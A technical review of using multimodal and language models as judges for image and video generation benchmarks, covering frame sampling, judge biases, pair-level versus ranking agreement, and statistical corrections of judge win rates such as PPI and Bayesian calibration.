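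Remeli and Hardt also didn't test models trained to win comparisons. Training a model to win with a particular judge can weaken the link between good style and accuracy, which the null model removed entirely.

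## Tests of multimodal models as judges of images and video

A multimodal judge rarely receives every frame of a video, whereas a model judge comparing two texts receives both in full. Software first selects still frames from the video, and may also shrink them and discard the sound. Each of these steps can remove a defect that a viewer would notice.

### What the judge receives

The judge in *Stream4D* (2026), a paper on video generation, receives two video files sampled at five frames per second. If the originals run at 30 frames per second, the judge receives only one frame in six and would usually miss a glitch that lasts one frame.

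*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark for video generators, varies the frames it gives its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, according to the quality being scored. The judge receives 32 frames from across the clip for composition or lighting, and 16 for whether people and scenes stay the same. For flicker, physics and human bodies, it receives about 12 frames, all from the first 60, which cover two seconds at 30 frames per second. Inbasekar and colleagues argue that such errors are clearest at the start of an action. But the clips last five to eight seconds, so the score for human bodies can't reflect a hand that deforms in the fourth second.

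Low resolution hides small defects. Several of VBench's measures shrink frames to 224 by 224 pixels, while the WorldJen judge receives them at full size. On the same 50 prompts, VBench ranked 11 of 15 pairs of models in the same order as people did, and the WorldJen judge matched people on all 15. The two methods also assess different things, so resolution may explain only part of the gap.

The WorldJen test omits sound for both the human raters and the judge. Neither can penalize a generator whose characters speak out of sync with their lips, so comparing the judge with the raters can't reveal the problem.

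The judge may not see the prompt. In WorldJen, a language model turns each prompt into ten questions for each quality being judged, and the judge gets only the questions. This makes the criteria easy to inspect, but a video can omit part of the prompt without losing points if no question covers it.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Pair-level agreement is the share of individual comparisons in which the judge and people choose the same output. Ranking-level agreement is how closely their rankings of the models match, usually measured with a rank correlation. Either can be high while the other is low.

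| Judge | People choose A | Judge chooses A | Same answer | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A in 70 comparisons at random | 70 | 70 | about 58 | Yes |
| Makes ten errors, all against A | 52 | 42 | 90 | No |

The random judge ranks the models correctly even though its choices don't depend on the outputs. The second judge is right in 90% of comparisons but still names the wrong overall winner. In general, a judge's win rate can differ from the human win rate by as much as the share of comparisons on which the judge and the humans disagree. The difference is large when the judge's errors mostly favour one model and small when they cancel out.

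The WorldJen study measured both kinds of agreement. Six generators each made one video for each of 50 prompts, giving 750 pairs of videos from the same prompt. Seven people cast 2,696 votes. They could not choose a tie and had to watch for at least ten seconds before voting. On average, two people who judged the same pair agreed 66.9% of the time.

The judge scored each video separately, on up to 160 questions, and the video with the higher average score won the pair. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to these results ranked all six models in the same order as humans did, a rank correlation of 1.

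| Model | Human rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,614 | 1,652 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1,572 | 1,628 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1,518 | 1,509 |
| LTX-2 | 1,479 | 1,504 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1,462 | 1,433 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1,355 | 1,274 |

Inbasekar and colleagues also tested how well the judge's scores predict individual votes. They used the votes on 30 prompts to set the weight of each quality, then predicted 1,043 votes on the other 20. The predictions were right 62.6% of the time, not far below the 66.9% agreement between two people.

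The models' human ratings alone predict the votes about as well as the judge does. If the votes were spread evenly over the 15 pairs of models, always choosing the video from the higher-rated model would predict about 65% of them without using the videos. The judge may therefore be good at telling which generators are better but poor at predicting which of two particular videos people will prefer. That would be enough for a leaderboard, but not for choosing the best of several clips.

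The perfect correlation also calls for caution, because the models fall into three groups, with two at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom, and differ little within each group. Inbasekar and colleagues interpret the result as agreement about the groups. Their claim that any method with the right groups would automatically score 1 is wrong, since twelve different orders respect the groups and only one matches the human order exactly. When they replaced Gemini with Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, the groups stayed the same but the correlation fell to 0.77.

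One co-author judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer both times for 89.7% of them, so most of the disagreement between raters probably reflects stable differences in taste or standards. However, this evidence comes from one person, who may have remembered some of the videos.

### Direct comparison in GenArena

*GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic leaderboard for image editing. The judge receives an instruction and two outputs and must pick one (forced choice). It judges each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. The leaderboard ranks models by Bradley–Terry score, counting each tie as half a win. The test's 6,086 prompts cover basic edits, edits that require reasoning, and images that combine several reference pictures.

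Li and colleagues compared this method with separate scoring. The table shows how often one small open model, Qwen3-VL 8B, agreed with human choices.

| Material and test | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Images, GenAI-Bench | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Image edits, GenAI-Bench | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| Image edits, EditScore-Bench | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Video, GenAI-Bench | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Video, VideoGen-RewardBench | 57.0% | 61.5% |

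The judge's answers were also more consistent with direct comparison. Krippendorff's α between its answers over five runs on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.73 to 0.86. However, the accuracy of UnifiedReward, a version of the same model trained to judge images, fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench with direct comparison.

The paper also reports that small open models overtook GPT-5, which reached 75.5% on EditScore-Bench. But GPT-5 scored outputs separately, while the open models compared outputs directly, so the result reflects the difference in method more than the difference in models.

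One test compared two methods of ranking seven image editors, using Arena's ranking as the human standard. Direct comparisons by Qwen3-VL 8B gave a rank correlation of 0.86 with Arena's ranking, with 3 of the 21 pairs of models in the wrong order. Separate scores from GPT-4.1 gave a correlation of 0.36, with 9 pairs in the wrong order. The two methods used different judges, and the separate scores came from several papers, so direct comparison may not explain the whole improvement.

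For the full leaderboard, Li and colleagues used a larger judge, Qwen3-VL 32B. Its two kinds of agreement moved almost independently.

| Type of task | Agreement with people on pairs | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Basic edits | 68.1% | 0.87 |
| Edits that take reasoning | 70.8% | 0.80 |
| Several reference images | 66.3% | 0.50 |

The drop to 0.50 comes largely from one model, GPT Image 1, which ranked second on the tasks with several reference images but eighth among the same nine models on Arena. Li and colleagues argue that Arena's prompts are simpler. If so, Arena's human ranking was a poor standard for these tasks, and the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the judge was inaccurate.

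### What happens when the judge may call a tie

GenArena forbids ties because of an experiment on GenAI-Bench, where the human labels include ties. With a tie option, the judge answered as follows.

| People's answer | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| B is better | 6.8% | 54.0% | 39.2% |
| Tie | 17.8% | 16.8% | 65.4% |

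The judge called a tie in nearly 40% of the pairs for which humans had picked a clear winner. Across all the pairs with a clear winner, it was right 54.9% of the time when it could call a tie and 83.9% when it had to pick a winner. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, it chose correctly in about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties. Landesberg's text judge did about as well on answers it had scored equally.

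Li and colleagues call this laziness bias and consider forced choice essential. But their accuracy figure counts ties as mistakes, which a win rate doesn't have to do. Suppose people prefer A in 60 of 100 pairs and B in the other 40, and the judge errs at the rates just given.

| Verdicts | A wins | Ties | B wins | Decisive | Half-credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
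| Judge, ties allowed | 36 | 38 | 25 | 59% | 55% |
| Judge, forced choice | 57 | 0 | 43 | 57% | 57% |

Allowing ties badly distorts the wins-only rate, which falls to 36%, and lowers the half-credit rate. The decisive rate is slightly closer to the human figure with ties than under forced choice, because the judge is right about 89% of the time when it picks a winner instead of a tie. Detecting A's lead with 90% power would also take slightly fewer pairs with ties allowed, about 550 compared with 570.

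Forced choice matters more when the goal is to pick the better of two images, but it makes the judge name a winner even when the two are equally good. When ties were allowed, the judge correctly recognised about two thirds of the pairs that people considered equal. Under forced choice, swapping the order of the images turns only some of the verdicts on these pairs back into ties.

### Changing the judge, or running it again

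*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image generators get facts right, such as how a convex lens bends light. Yu and colleagues ranked ten generators using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to a list of pass-or-fail questions about each image. They then reran Gemini with the same settings and also tried two other judges.

| Judge | Agreement with people on questions | Human-labelled errors found | Rank correlation with first run |
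|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first run | 94.5% | 80% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, second run | 91.7% | 74% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% | 73% | 0.94 |
| GPT 5.5 | 91.3% | 69% | 0.94 |

The top two generators never changed, and no generator moved more than two places. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.82 in all three cases, so 4 of the 45 pairs of generators swapped order. Running the same judge twice therefore changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. Without the rerun, a reader would probably have attributed the shifts to the new judges.

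Five people labelled 288 questions from 50 of the images and were unanimous on 82.6%. They split four to one or three to two on the rest, so two people agreed on 90% to 93% of questions on average. The judges' agreement was similar, at 91% to 95%, though it was measured on a larger set of 480 images. Yu and colleagues had used half of those images to refine the judge's instructions, so agreement may be lower on new images.

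A judge can have high accuracy and still miss many errors, because the answer to most questions is "pass". The published figures imply that people answered "fail" to about 21% of them, so a judge that passed everything would be about 79% accurate. GPT 5.5 missed nearly a third of the errors that people found. If a judge misses one generator's typical errors more often than another's, the first generator will rank too high.

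In a small audit, Yu and colleagues tested how the judge's errors affected the ranking by correcting them on 50 images from five generators. First place didn't change, but second and third swapped.

In WorldJen, a second run of Gemini 3 Flash on all 300 videos lowered LTX-2's rating by 65 points and dropped it from fourth place to fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested on 20 of the prompts, gave scores about a point lower than Gemini's on the five-point scale but ranked the models in the same order.

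### Position, stickers and invented opinions

Position bias can be severe with images. Huang, Song and Chen (*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, 2026) tested five judges on real image edits. Swapping the order of two edits reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's decisions, while repeating the question in the same order reversed only 1.0% to 10.5%. A judge that answers a repeated question consistently can therefore still have position bias.

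*MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compares videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, reports the same problem. Three runs of Gemini 3 Pro with the videos in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of pairs, but win rates moved sharply when the order changed, because the judge favoured the video in position A. The study still put the human-edited video first every time when it compared the judge with human raters, and took the majority of three runs. Taking the majority reduces random variation but does not remove the bias toward the first video.

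Some video judges are more consistent when the order of a pair is swapped. *AesRM* (2026) describes a model trained to judge how videos look. It reversed its preference after a swap on fewer than 20% of pairs, and on about 10% in GenAI-Bench. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), where judges compare text answers to questions about videos, Qwen-3.8-Max chose the same position after a swap 14.8% of the time, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B did so 49.1% of the time. These rates come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable.

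Huang and colleagues also added information or decoration that should not affect the score, and measured how much each judge's marks changed on a 1-to-10 scale. All five judges gave higher marks when falsely told that most other evaluators liked the edit. Adding a small sticker to the image shifted marks more than any change to the whole picture, such as extra brightness.

Adding a sticker to the image changed Qwen 3.5's score for following the instruction by an average of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.2 when the researchers put the image through the same process unchanged. The sticker had nothing to do with the instruction, so this is clear evidence that it distracted the model. The sticker's effect on the score for preserving the rest of the picture is harder to interpret. People checked that it left the requested edit intact, but it is still an unrequested change, and a careful person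 might lower that score too.

These cues affect win rates when they appear in one model's outputs but not the other's. For example, if one generator adds a watermark and its rival doesn't, randomizing the order of the outputs won't remove the effect.

### Defects that unfold over time

*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice faults in long videos. The judge chooses between a video made by people and a copy in which a few clips have been damaged, so the right answer is known. Some of the damage is visible in a single frame, such as low contrast or a replaced background. Other damage shows only over time: five clips moved to the wrong place, five clips removed, or clips frozen that should contain motion.

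The videos averaged 19 minutes, and the longest ran for nearly three hours. The judges, which included GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL 235B, received one frame per second, with the longer side reduced to 512 pixels. People chose the better video 84.7% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the kind of damage. Automatic methods did worse than people on nine of the ten kinds, especially at checking events or objects against the description. Nearly all the automatic methods became less accurate as the videos got longer.

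Matsuda and colleagues kept only pairs in which people found the damage clear. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, this left 58.3% of the original pairs, and only 26.7% of those with erased objects. Human accuracy therefore looks higher than it would on unfiltered pairs. The filtering also means that the faults the judges missed were ones people could plainly see, which is a more serious failure than missing subtle ones.

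Artificial damage may differ from the mistakes that real generators make. As a partial check, the researchers ranked the automatic methods on short videos twice, by how well they spotted damaged copies and by how well they compared human-made videos with generated ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83, but the check covered only how well the videos matched their descriptions.

*Omni-Judge* tested sound and short-lived visual faults in generated videos. Six doctoral students and Qwen3-Omni scored videos that Sora 2 and Veo 3 had made from 300 prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between the students' and the model's scores for individual videos, and shows which generator had the higher average.

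| Quality | Correlation, Sora 2 | Correlation, Veo 3 | People's leader | Judge's leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound matches prompt | 0.35 | 0.26 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 |
| Sound is pleasing | 0.29 | 0.15 | Veo 3 | Sora 2 |
| Video is attractive | 0.22 | 0.09 | Veo 3 | Veo 3 |
| Sound quality | 0.18 | 0.10 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 |
| Sound and motion in time | 0.16 | 0.05 | Veo 3 | Sora 2 |
| Sound, video and prompt match | 0.15 | 0.22 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 |
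| Video matches prompt | 0.15 | 0.08 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 |
| Sound matches video | 0.12 | 0.16 | Sora 2 | Sora 2 |
| Video quality | 0.02 | −0.04 | Veo 3 | Veo 3 |

The judge was most useful for deciding whether the sound suited the prompt. Its scores for video quality, which covers flicker and frozen frames, were unrelated to people's scores for the same videos. It nevertheless gave the higher average to the same generator as people did, but with only two generators, that could easily be luck. For attractive video, people gave Veo 3 a lead of 0.41 points, while the judge gave it a lead of 0.02.

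The researchers attribute the weak results for video quality and timing to the small number of frames given to the judge, but sending more frames didn't reliably help. A version of the model that reasons before answering did best on video quality at three frames per second, but the correlation for Sora 2 was still only 0.13. Qwen3-Omni was trained on videos with low frame rates, which may explain why it makes poor use of extra frames.

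The human scores may also be part of the problem, because they differed little between videos. Sora 2 and Veo 3 both averaged above 4.3 out of 5 for video quality.

### One-sided contests and one-sided errors

*Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches the web for facts and reference pictures, then writes a detailed prompt for a video generator. Five people each judged every pair of videos, one made with Loupe and one without, in a test with 100 pairs for each of three generators and no tie option. They preferred the Loupe version 89% of the time with MiniMax-H3, 85% with Wan 3.0 and 73% with Seedance 2.0. Seedance was the strongest of the three on its own, which left less room for Loupe to improve its videos.

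Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same 300 pairs. It scored each video separately and compared the two directly only when their scores tied. Its overall preference matched the human majority on 87.67% of pairs.

When one side wins most comparisons, a judge can reach high agreement with people by always choosing that side. Zeng and colleagues describe their preference rates as shares of 500 individual choices per generator, so each rate could be any multiple of 0.2%. But all 15 rates for single generators are whole percentages, so they are probably shares of majority verdicts on 100 pairs. In that case, a judge that always chose Loupe would agree with the majority at exactly the reported preference rate for Loupe.

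| Quality | Always choosing Loupe | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the request | 83.3% | 87.7% | 4.3 points |
| Correct appearance | 89.0% | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| Actions and their order | 75.3% | 85.7% | 10.3 |
| Attractiveness | 68.3% | 80.3% | 12.0 |
| Overall | 82.3% | 87.7% | 5.3 |

Gemini's agreement is highest on correct appearance, where it barely beats the fixed answer. Its agreement on attractiveness is the lowest but also the most informative. If the preference rates count individual choices, a judge could match the majority on as many as 95% of pairs overall by giving the fixed answer without watching the videos, and Gemini might do worse than that.

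The agreement figure also doesn't show which way the errors went. Gemini disagreed with the majority on 37 of the 300 pairs. If the majority preferred Loupe on 247 pairs, Gemini's win rate for Loupe could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how many of those 37 errors were in Loupe's favour.

Errors in Loupe's favour are a particular concern because Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced the examples used to train Loupe to search and write prompts. Loupe may have learned habits that Gemini favours more than people do, much as the model that helped select VISTA's videos may favour them. Zeng and colleagues could check this by splitting the 37 disagreements into those where Gemini chose the Loupe video and those where it chose the other one.

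## Correcting a model judge with a small set of human labels

A judge's mistakes distort a win rate only when they favour one model more than the other. To measure this imbalance, researchers can ask people to label a small sample of the comparisons, called the calibration set, and count the judge's mistakes in each direction. They can then use those counts to correct the judge's win rate on the thousands of comparisons without human labels.

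### Two error rates and a correction

Suppose a judge compares models A and B and must pick one. Its sensitivity, *q*₁, is how often it picks B when people prefer B. Its specificity, *q*₀, is how often it picks A when people prefer A. The terms come from medicine, where they describe how often a test detects a disease and how often it clears a healthy patient.

Let θ be the share of comparisons in which people prefer B, and *p* the share in which the judge picks B. The judge picks B correctly in θ*q*₁ of all comparisons and wrongly in (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀) of them. So

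*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

and solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge picks B in 58% of 1,000 comparisons, with *q*₁ = 0.90 and *q*₀ = 0.70. The corrected rate is 0.28/0.60, or about 46.7%, so people prefer A.

| | Judge picks B | Judge picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer B | 420 | 47 | 467 |
| People prefer A | 160 | 373 | 533 |
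| Total | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The judge wrongly gave 160 comparisons to B and 47 to A. With these error rates, it would name B the winner whenever B's true win rate was above 33%. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ were equal and better than chance, the judge would move every win rate towards 50% without changing the winner. With both at 0.80, a true rate of 60% would become 56%.

### Why more verdicts don't remove the bias

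The ordinary 95% interval around the judge's 58% runs from 55% to 61% with 1,000 verdicts, and from 57.7% to 58.3% with 100,000. Neither interval contains the true rate of 46.7%, because more verdicts only make the estimate of how often the judge picks B more precise.

Significance tests can be unreliable even when a model judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated judges with various biases and ran standard significance tests on their scores. In one case with yes-or-no verdicts, Cohen's κ between the judge and people was 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect. The tests still found a difference that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

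Arawjo also found the problem in real data. Six model judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and κ between their average score and human scores was 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). A corrected test that combined the judges' scores with the sample of human scores also showed no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the corrected test with 300 different random samples, and the difference was significant in 5% of them.

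### Two tests on Arena votes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the correction formula on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models. People preferred the weakest model, LLaMA-13B, to a randomly chosen opponent 21% of the time, and the strongest, GPT-4, 85% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, the researchers estimated the judge's error rates from a random 10% of the human votes, then used them to correct the win rate it gave on the other 90%.

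On average, the judge's raw win rates were wrong for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The researchers also calculated a 95% interval that allows for uncertainty in both *p* and the error rates. Coverage, the share of trials in which the interval contained the human win rate, was between 95% and 99%, so the intervals were reliable. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, much wider than the 6-point gap between the human win rates for Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5-3B.

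A corrected win rate is less biased but noisier, so it can produce a worse ranking. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method ranked all six models in the same order as humans did.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Correct order, raw | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

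GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already gave nearly the right order, so with few human labels the correction mostly added noise. The correction helped once the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, but that left fewer comparisons for the ranking, which is probably why the raw result fell from 86% to 61%.

The same correction did much worse in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, where Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on newer models. They used Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They calibrated on a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models. The corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful.

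The main reason is the formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than chance. In the worked example *J* is 0.60, so a one-point error in *p* becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate. Chen and colleagues found *J* between 0.14 and 0.46 in the six combinations of judge and model pair they tested. With a *J* of 0.14, a one-point error in *p* becomes an error of about seven points.

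The contests were also much closer than those between the older models, and close contests are usually harder to judge. Claude's true win rates were 52.3%, 49.6% and 45.1%.

### How prediction-powered inference works

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the same labels but never divides by *J*. Suppose the judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts and picks B in 58% of them. Researchers draw another 200 comparisons at random from the same source, and both people and the judge assess them. In this calibration set, the judge picks B in 60% of comparisons and people prefer B in 48%. The judge therefore overstates B's win rate by 12 points, and subtracting this from 58% gives 46%. In symbols,

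PPI estimate = *p* − (*p*(cal) − *h*(cal))

where *p*(cal) is the judge's rate in the calibration set and *h*(cal) is the human rate there.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate instead:

PPI++ estimate = *h*(cal) + λ(*p* − *p*(cal))

In the example, the judge picked B in 60% of the calibration set but only 58% of the main set. The calibration set probably happens to contain a few too many prompts that suit B, so the human rate of 48% is probably a little high. The weight λ determines how far to adjust it. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 48 − 0.6 × 2, or 46.8%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Software chooses the value that should make the estimate least noisy, so a poor judge gets little weight.

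The table shows roughly how precise each method is with 10,000 judge verdicts and 200 human labels, using the error rates from the worked example. The last column shows how many human labels are needed for the interval around 46.7% to just exclude 50%, assuming unlimited judge verdicts for methods that use them.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval | Labels to exclude 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
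| Judge alone | 58.0% | ±1.0 points | Never correct |
| Correction formula | 46.7% | ±9.2 | 1,480 |
| Human labels alone | 46.7% | ±6.9 | 860 |
| PPI | 46.7% | ±6.2 | 670 |
| PPI++ | 46.7% | ±5.5 | 540 |

The correction formula does worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ and discards their direct evidence about how often people prefer B. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the correction formula with any imperfect judge that is better than chance. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is the most precise method possible for two-way verdicts without further assumptions. A maximum-likelihood estimate, which fits θ and both error rates to all the data at once, does equally well.

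In the Arena test, PPI intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, while PPI++ and maximum likelihood gave intervals of 27 to 30 points, with coverage close to the intended 90%. These are much narrower than 76 to 96 points. But the ordinary formula would give intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so the judges seem to have added almost no precision.

PPI also handles ties easily, because the same subtraction corrects a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. With ties, the correction formula needs six error rates instead of two, one for each way the judge can mistake a win, tie or loss for another, and therefore more labels.

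### Bayesian calibration

In *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the correction formula but treat its inputs as uncertain. Suppose people preferred B in 93 labelled comparisons and the judge agreed in 84 of them. Then *q*₁ is about 0.90, but 0.85 or 0.95 would also be plausible. A program draws random values of *q*₁, *q*₀ and *p* from their plausible ranges, with likelier values coming up more often, and uses the formula to calculate a win rate. It repeats this 10,000 times to produce a range of plausible win rates, and the researchers report their average or most common value.

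Their other method, a Bayesian version of the Dawid–Skene model, combines several judges and can work without any human labels. It estimates the true preferences and each judge's error rates together, giving more weight to judges whose verdicts fit the overall pattern. The researchers tested both methods on stories and summaries, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro with three prompts each. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when the most common value is used as the estimated win rate.

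| Material | Raw judges | Dawid–Skene, no human labels | Dawid–Skene, labels from another pair of models | Random draws, labels from another pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 13.2 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 11.2 |

All the corrections helped on SummEval, but on HANNA they all did worse than the raw verdicts. One likely reason is that the Dawid–Skene model assumes the judges' errors are independent. Six judges built from two models probably share many biases, and the method can count a shared bias as the truth.

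Human labels for the same pair of models worked better. Gao and colleagues found that labelling about 30% of the comparisons was generally enough to improve on the raw judges. But the raw judges are a weak baseline at that point, because a researcher with that many labels can simply report the human win rate.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, using maximum likelihood with constraints. One version allows the error rates to vary with the kind of output.

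### Calibrating the size of the judge's preference

A judge may give a score instead of just naming a winner. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, proposes turning the gap between two scores into a probability that people, or another trusted source, would prefer the first answer. If *z* is the gap, one simple version is

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*z*))

where the labelled comparisons determine β. Averaging these probabilities over all the prompts gives the estimated win rate, with ties counting as half a win. Sood obtained β = 4.26 for one judge, so a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 means a 60.5% chance of winning, and a gap of zero means 50%.

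This approach keeps information that a plain verdict discards. The formula above treats both models alike, though, so it can correct a judge's overconfidence but not its favouritism towards one model. If the judge scores B too highly because B writes longer answers, the formula still converts those extra points into a higher win rate for B. Sood suggests letting the probabilities also depend on length or topic. In a related proposal, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence so that it is approximately correct within many groups of comparisons, not just on average.

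The evidence for Sood's proposal is thin. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5, not people. In 49 comparisons of answers to the same prompt, the judge gave equal scores in 46.9% and agreed with GPT-5 in 22 of the other 26. It agreed in all 18 that involved a deliberately unhelpful answer, but in only four of the remaining eight. Sood doesn't test how close the corrected win rates come to the true ones.

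Researchers also need human labels to decide which of a judge's preferences to remove. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a method that removes a judge's preference for length. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. PPI avoids this mistake because it removes only the part of the judge's preference that the human raters don't share.

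### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on *r*², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With *m* human labels and *N* comparisons in total, Arawjo gives the equivalent number of human labels as

*m* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *m*/*N*))

In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, a judge with *r*² = 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.6 labels on average, and one with *r*² = 0.6 made it worth about 2.3. A judge with *r*² = 0.2 gave almost no gain in the worst case. Arawjo therefore recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. Even then, the saving can be small in absolute terms, as 30 human labels combined with 300 judge scores are worth about as much as 47 human labels alone.

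Disagreement between people also limits how many human labels a judge can save. A judge can't predict the part of a person's vote that other people don't share, so *r*² can't exceed the intraclass correlation of the human votes. The 66.9% agreement between people in the WorldJen study implies a correlation of about 0.34 if both sides win equally often. Even with an ideal judge, 100 single votes would then give only as much precision as about 150 votes without a judge. Using the majority answer of several raters raises this limit, but each label then requires several votes.

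*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, 2024) shows that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

The correction formula requires a more accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculated when it gives a better estimate than the human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. In an even contest with *q*₀ = *q*₁, the judge must agree with people more than 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

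They also report that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide. But in that example the judge picks the model 30% of the time and *q*₀ is 0.70, so the corrected win rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. For the 46.7% in the worked example, 200 labels give an interval about 18 points wide.

### When the calibration set doesn't match

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs human labels for a random sample of the comparisons under study. Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each model or condition and keeping any examples used to improve the judge's instructions out of the calibration set. If those examples are included, the judge will look more accurate on the calibration set than it is on other comparisons, and the correction will be too small.

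The correction formula has one advantage over PPI, which is that it stays accurate when B's true win rate changes between the calibration set and the new comparisons, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Suppose *q*₁ stays at 0.90 and *q*₀ at 0.70, but B wins 75% of the calibration comparisons and only 50% of the new ones. The judge's mistakes cancel out in the calibration set, so PPI makes no correction and reports 60% for the new comparisons, while the formula correctly gives 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations and consider it a reason to prefer the formula when the calibration labels are old.

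However, a judge's error rates probably change with the win rate. A much stronger model tends to win clearly and lose narrowly, so a judge can recognise its wins more easily than its losses. Gao and colleagues suggest this is why, in their data, Gemini 1.0 Pro agreed with people on 78% of one side's wins but 53% of the other's.

Small changes in the judge's error rates can change which model wins after correction. If *q*₀ falls from 0.70 to 0.60 in the worked example, the judge picks B in 63.3% of comparisons. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 55.6%, which makes B the winner again. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100%. The error rates came from a full test set, but most of the scores were for easier subsets.

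A corrected win rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the error rates don't fit the data. The code published by Lee and colleagues replaces such results with 0 or 100%, so anyone using it should check the value before the code replaces it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether researchers can reuse a judge's error rates on one model's answers for another model. Two judges marked test answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

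| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

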